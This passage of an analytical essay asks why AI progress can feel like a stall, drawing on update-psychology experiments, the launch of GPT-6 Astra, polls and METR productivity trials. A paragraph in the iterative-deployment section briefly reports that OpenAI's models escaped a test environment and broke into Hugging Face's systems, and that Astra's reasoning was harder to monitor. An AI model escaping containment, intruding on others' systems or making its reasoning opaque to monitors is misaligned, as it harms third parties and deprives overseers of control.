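People who got a single update used a worse program for half the session and still liked it significantly more than people who had everything from the beginning. Amirpur and colleagues attribute this to surprise. An unexpected update makes the software better than people expected, and they enjoy the difference. This is a case where dividing the same progress, as in the 100-point example, increases what people feel.

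With three updates the benefit was smaller and no longer significant. Amirpur and colleagues conclude that updates stop pleasing people when they come so often that people expect them. If they are right, steady AI progress should feel like a stall only to people who have got used to its pace.

The evidence is thin, however. The group with three updates scored 0.26 points below the group with one, and with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. A year later, much the same team found the opposite. *The role of software updates in information systems continuance* (2016), by Fleischmann, Amirpur and colleagues, reported that people liked frequent feature updates better than occasional ones that bundled several features. Either there is no point at which updates become tiresome, or that point depends on details that differed between the experiments.

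The 2016 experiment also found that only new features had this effect. Technical updates, which fix faults without adding anything visible, did not improve people's opinion of the software. Many AI releases are more like technical updates, because the model makes fewer mistakes or answers sooner but gains no visible new feature, such as the ability to speak or use a web browser.

In an online experiment, Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues found that people valued features added in later updates even when each update was small, though less so if the software already had plenty of features, as ChatGPT has for years. In another experiment, based on written scenarios, Fleischmann and colleagues found that removing a feature severely hurt people's opinion of the software. Thaler's account of losses would suggest this result, and GPT-4o's admirers reacted similarly when OpenAI removed the model.

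In the word-processor experiment, participants had to click "Ok" on a message announcing each update before they could carry on, so they couldn't miss an improvement. The experiment shows that people who notice small improvements don't necessarily value them less, but it can't show whether small releases go unnoticed.

### How people received GPT-6 Astra

If a run of small releases makes a later model less surprising, GPT-6 Astra should have been a disappointment, because it came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 and was the seventh full-size model since GPT-5.

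OpenAI presented it as more than another update. Axios (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap" and ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". But OpenAI had made a similar promise about GPT-5, so a grand announcement doesn't guarantee a good reception.

This time many people outside the company agreed. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter round-up of first-day reactions, counted 36 million views and 164,000 likes for the launch within nine hours, well ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The strongest praise was for Astra's use of ordinary computer programs, 3D modelling and long pieces of office work. Willison had Astra build a jewelled egg from a single picture in the 3D program Blender, which took just under 18 minutes.

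Independent test results were much more mixed. Willison (2026) noted that Astra only equalled GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index and was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI published the same comparison with Sol, giving Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Latent Space adds that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at the highest setting and did slightly worse on several tests. In one evaluation of long office tasks, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

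On other tests the gain was very large. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under 20%. Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. But Astra's score on Epoch AI's index was 169, six points above the previous record and within the range expected from the existing trend.

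How much progress people perceive evidently depends on something Artificial Analysis's index doesn't capture. Many people called GPT-5 a flop even though it had ranked first on the index at its highest setting, while Astra was only level with its predecessor and many people called it a leap.

One commentator quoted by Latent Space thought Astra was only 5–10% better for general use. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepted before trying Astra that it was a step change, but wrote that "We might be getting hedonically adapted" to demonstrations of what AI can do. He proposed judging it by whether it would raise world GDP by 5 or 10%, end poverty or write a passable literary essay. Few people would have asked that of a chatbot in 2022, so Romero's standard had risen, but he was still impressed.

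### What two launches can and can't show

Astra's reception is good evidence that frequent releases don't make every later release feel small. But it is weak evidence on whether most small releases get less notice than they deserve, because Astra may have been a larger step than the models before it.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Wait since the last full-size model | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
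| Gain on Epoch AI's index | 3 points over o3 | 6 points over the previous record |
| Most visible change | Automatic switching between models | Working directly in other software |
| First users | Everyone, including free users | Selected organisations, then paying customers |
| Older models in ChatGPT | Removed from the menu at once | GPT-5.6 Sol due to stay until December |

OpenAI trained Astra in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. That single release brought a gain of six points on Epoch AI's index, about five months of progress at the recent pace. In the 100-point example, a user used to monthly steps of 4.17 points would still notice a sudden step of 20 or 30, which is what we would expect if small releases hide progress.

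Whether people notice progress also depends on the kind of improvement. People could watch a video of Astra building a 3D scene and see at once that this was new. GPT-5's improvements on o3 were harder to see. If OpenAI had spread Astra's computer skills over ten releases, each might have looked like a minor fix, but nobody can test this.

Astra's launch also had problems. The announcement page broke, and paying customers complained that online personalities had access before they did. OpenAI compensated subscribers for each day they waited. Launch problems therefore can't fully explain GPT-5's bad first week. However, OpenAI chose many of Astra's first testers, while GPT-5's first critics included people who had just lost their favourite model.

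Even the pace of releases is disputed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' "breakneck pace", and Engadget's launch report suggested that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while. Two cheaper versions of GPT-6 came out 19 days later. If readers believed major releases were rare, Astra may have seemed more impressive to them than it would have among frequent releases. People who follow every company saw frequent releases instead, because Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates that week.

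A company could test whether small releases hide progress by giving one randomly chosen group of customers every new model for a year while another group kept the old one. It would then move both groups to the same new model on the same day and ask them to rate it and say how much AI had improved over the year. If small releases hide progress, the group that received every model should report less improvement.

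### Releasing in steps on purpose

OpenAI doesn't want its models to surprise people. Its CEO, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that AI and surprise don't go together. The company's policy of *iterative deployment* is to release a system, watch how people use and misuse it, correct what goes wrong, and then release a stronger one. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it looked for signs of misuse. In early 2023 it argued that gradual change gives people and governments time to understand AI and adapt, and that mistakes do less harm while the systems are still weak.

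In the 100-point example, monthly releases give people half of the improvement by the end of the first year. A school could try out new kinds of homework on a 50-point model before it had to deal with a 100-point one, which it couldn't do if the company released everything in month 24. Small releases can also expose faults early, as happened with the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025.

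Lovely's worry that small releases make people indifferent also counts against this policy, because alarm may fade just as surprise does. Each release might raise public concern a little, only for it to fade as people get used to the new systems. If politicians act only when concern passes a certain level, it could stay below that level while the systems become far more powerful, and society would not have used the two years it had to adapt.

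Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that it was never meant to cause alarm. A legislature that has watched people use AI for two years should write better rules than one that has a few weeks to react to a shock. But this works only if someone is paying attention in the meantime, and surprise, which iterative deployment is designed to avoid, is one of the usual reasons people pay attention.

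In 2026, people who follow AI closely were still reacting strongly to new developments. Axios described considerable concern at Astra's launch that AI was developing faster than society could adjust. That concern had grown since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Several researchers were also alarmed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers Latent Space quoted, wrote that losing this way of checking models would be "a major tragedy".

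A break-in and a specific safety finding caused these worries, and neither depended on how much better Astra was than GPT-5.6. So frequent releases don't prevent alarm when something dramatic happens. They might still dull people's response when ability rises steadily without any incident, which is the case Lovely had in mind.

OpenAI also released Astra in stages. It delayed the model for extra safety tests and gave it to selected organisations first. The public version refuses some advanced cybersecurity tasks, which OpenAI planned to allow gradually for people defending their own systems. Staging access gives society some time to prepare without hiding how large the advance is, because everyone learns on the first day what the full model can do. But that time is much shorter, since most of Astra's customers waited days rather than years.

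### OpenAI's side-by-side answers

A company that releases models gradually can still show people how much those models have improved. An OpenAI web page gives five models' answers to the same 14 prompts. The models are GPT-1 from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, an early instruction-following model from 2021, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-5. The page leaves out GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so readers go straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which almost no users did.

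The progress between 2018 and 2023 is obvious when you read different models' answers to the same prompt in a row. Asked for a limerick about a dog, GPT-1 produced a fragment of a story about a woman who didn't want to lie to someone. GPT-2 wrote five lines, ending with "But all they want is human skin to lick". The 2021 model wrote a clumsy verse about a dog called Rex, and GPT-4 wrote a recognisable limerick about a dog from Peru.

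The page shows progress less clearly for the years when people complained of a stall. GPT-4 can already write a limerick easily, so GPT-5 has little room to do better. When asked what it would say to a future OpenAI model, GPT-4 produced a disclaimer about having no personal desires and a list of five topics, from medical uses to AI safety. GPT-5's answer was warmer and had more interesting questions. The answers differ mostly in manner, and some people might prefer the older one. *GPT-1 was a comedic genius*, a LessWrong post, goes further and often favors GPT-1's answers, describing their accidental jokes as brilliant.

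OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it has an incentive to make its progress look impressive. A more convincing page would let visitors enter their own questions or include tasks that GPT-4 failed at, such as repairing a large program.

How large progress looks depends heavily on the age of the model used for comparison. In the phone experiments, people were less eager to upgrade when reminded of the phone they already owned, which did most of what the new one could do. But a reminder of GPT-1 makes progress look larger, because GPT-1 could do almost nothing that people now expect.

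## Who feels that AI is standing still, and how far feeling tracks measurement

Most of the complaints that AI has stalled came from reviewers, subscribers and programmers, who use AI far more than most people do. In polls of the general public, most people say it is moving fast.

### Polls on whether AI is moving too fast

In late September 2026, three weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought it was about right.

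Whether people say AI is advancing "too fast" depends partly on what they want. Two people can agree on how quickly it is improving and still answer differently because one welcomes it and the other fears for their job. In this poll, 76% of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans, though both have access to the same chatbots. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He could have the same worry even if this year's chatbots were no better than last year's.

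For the same reason, the 8% who said "too slowly" don't show how many people feel that AI has stalled. Someone impatient for new medicines might call even rapid progress too slow, while someone who thinks AI has stopped improving, and is glad, might call the pace about right. The 64% are easier to interpret, because people who think AI has stopped improving would have little reason to say it is developing too quickly. Some of them may have been thinking of data centres or layoffs, though, rather than better models.

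Other polls that year gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 63% said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in early May. The difference between 63% and 71% isn't evidence of a trend, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and Pew let people say they weren't sure, which 16% did.

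### Faster than people expected

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, came closer to measuring how fast AI progress feels. It asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Of those polled, 51% said faster, 38% said about as fast, and only 8% said not as fast. Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to say "faster", a much smaller gap than the 22 points in the AP-NORC poll, so the answers probably depend less on what people want.

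Some of the 38% may have got used to rapid progress, but few people were disappointed. Experience with AI didn't seem to make people harder to surprise. In Generation Z, 64% said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, yet 54% of each group said AI was moving faster than they had expected. But age is a rough proxy for experience, and someone can know a lot about AI without having tried many models.

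People's expectations could also have been low after all the talk of a stall in 2025, which would make ordinary progress look surprisingly fast. And someone can be surprised by the pace without thinking it has increased. Many answers must have come partly from the news, since only about one adult in four uses a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

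### Little change in daily life

Quinnipiac also asked people in April 2025 and March 2026 how much AI affected their day-to-day lives, and the answers hardly changed. In the later poll, 21% said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all. Over the same eleven months, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. METR's time horizon for the best models grew about sixfold in the same period.

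People were using better models for more things without feeling that AI mattered more in their lives. This is the strongest sign in any of these polls that people feel AI has stalled, but it has at least two possible explanations. Someone who now asks a chatbot instead of a search engine may no longer think of that as AI affecting their life. Or the new uses may not matter much, in which case the feeling is accurate.

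Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found a similar contrast in a May 2026 poll for Elon University. In the poll, 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the previous week, but only 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to do so within five years. The Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, described AI as both "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

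In a longer series of polls, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, as ChatGPT spread and GPT-4 came out. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, through three years of better models. That looks like people getting used to AI, but the question wouldn't show whether people who were already concerned became more so.

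Some employees do sound disappointed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the software company GoTo in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped and 86% admitted they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. Like many of GPT-5's critics, these employees were comparing AI with what they had heard about it, so their answers don't show whether they thought it had stopped improving.

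### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

If most people don't see the gains, the public should rate today's AI lower than the people who build it do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked much the same questions of American adults and of staff at Anthropic, their own company. They listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional.

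The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed widely about the future. Only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Employed adults thought, on average, that AI could do the work of 28% of their working hours by then, while staff put the figure for their own jobs at 75%.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary by 박정환 on a Korean programmers' forum, describes the surveys' methods. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, which may have made the groups look more alike because the remaining respondents were probably better informed. When Morning Consult repeated the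 questions in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

The agreement about the present is evidence that most people haven't missed what AI can do. But the surveys didn't cover how good respondents thought AI used to be. Someone who thinks AI was nearly this capable two years ago will expect less from it by 2030 than someone who remembers how limited it was. A shifting baseline could therefore explain why people who agree about today's AI disagree about its future. They could also disagree because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join Anthropic, and its employees benefit financially if they turn out to be right.

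Sacher and colleagues think the main difference is in people's experience of AI. Among American adults who use it at work, 26% said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. People who hand over that much work have many chances to notice when a new model does it better.

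The public wasn't predicting a stall either. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to work out what each person's answers implied for growth in US GDP in 2030. The median was 5.4% for American adults, roughly twice the usual rate, and 17.1% for employees.

### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

Experts who follow the measurements closely can be surprised too. On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the best model's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra explains that the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about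 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

The following month METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. Even if the horizon had gone back to doubling every 196 days, METR's long-run figure, it would have reached about 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, which would require a doubling about every 100 days, close to METR's estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024.

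The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to prove the January forecast wrong. Cotra also found that, of the 19 software tasks in the tests that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether 100 hours was a better guess.

Cotra had noticed AI's progress and knew the doubling times, but found it hard to decide whether the next year would more closely resemble the average since 2019 or the faster recent period. A low forecast is therefore poor evidence that people stop noticing improvement. Cotra's reaction to Opus 4.6 also shows that someone can follow years of releases and still be astonished by a new one.

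### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also feel more benefit from AI than they get. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, so the tasks with and without AI should have been about equally difficult. The programmers then recorded how long each task took.

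In a trial with programmers, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Qi and Wang note that the programmers had expected AI to make them more than 20% faster, and still believed afterward that it had saved them time.

The trial measured how much AI helped at one point in time, so it doesn't show how well people judge the difference between two models. But these programmers got the direction of a 19% effect wrong in their own work, so an untested impression that a new model is slightly better than the last, or no better, deserves little weight.

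METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results no longer show a slowdown (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten from the first trial, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
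| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any single task took.

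METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its results suggest, because the experiment left out the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Its later progress report goes further, describing the effect of recent models as "material acceleration". So the 19% slowdown is good evidence about early 2025 but not about AI tools in late 2026.

Programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even though those in the first experiment had badly misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up across all tasks in the second experiment, but 12% on those that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

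Estimates from inside AI companies are much higher. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents at least doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

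Misjudging AI can also change how much people gain from it. Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among several projects. If the worker underrates AI, they put too much effort into each project, finish fewer, and benefit less when the AI improves. Someone convinced that AI has stalled could therefore get less out of a better model, which would seem to confirm their opinion. If the worker overrates AI, they do too little themselves, and a more capable AI can sometimes make the overall results worse.

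### Which groups feel a stall

The clearest complaints that AI had stalled came from people who compared GPT-5 with o3 or a recent rival, and from critics such as Newport and Marcus. The American public mostly thinks AI is moving fast but doesn't feel a growing effect on daily life. Anthropic's staff expect rapid progress to continue. Developers have sent a growing share of their work to cheaper models, but METR had trouble finding programmers who would work without AI, even for pay.

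The polls suggest that AI is still improving but that each gain is worth less to most people, since many Americans are using AI for more things without feeling that it matters more to them. If AI's capabilities had stopped growing, people in every group should have noticed, but people in every group have not.

The shifting-baseline view predicts that the heaviest users will feel a stall most, which fits GPT-5's critics but not Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's staff may keep noticing progress because they give each new model harder work, or they may have been unusually optimistic from the start. One programmer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The programmer had clearly come to expect more, and so strongly disliked going back, but did not suggest that AI had stopped improving.

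The best explanation for the difference between Anthropic's staff and everyone else is that the gains fall on tasks most users never try. But ordinary Americans and Anthropic's staff gave similar answers about what AI can do now, so many people seem to know that AI has become much more capable even though they haven't had much use for the new abilities themselves.
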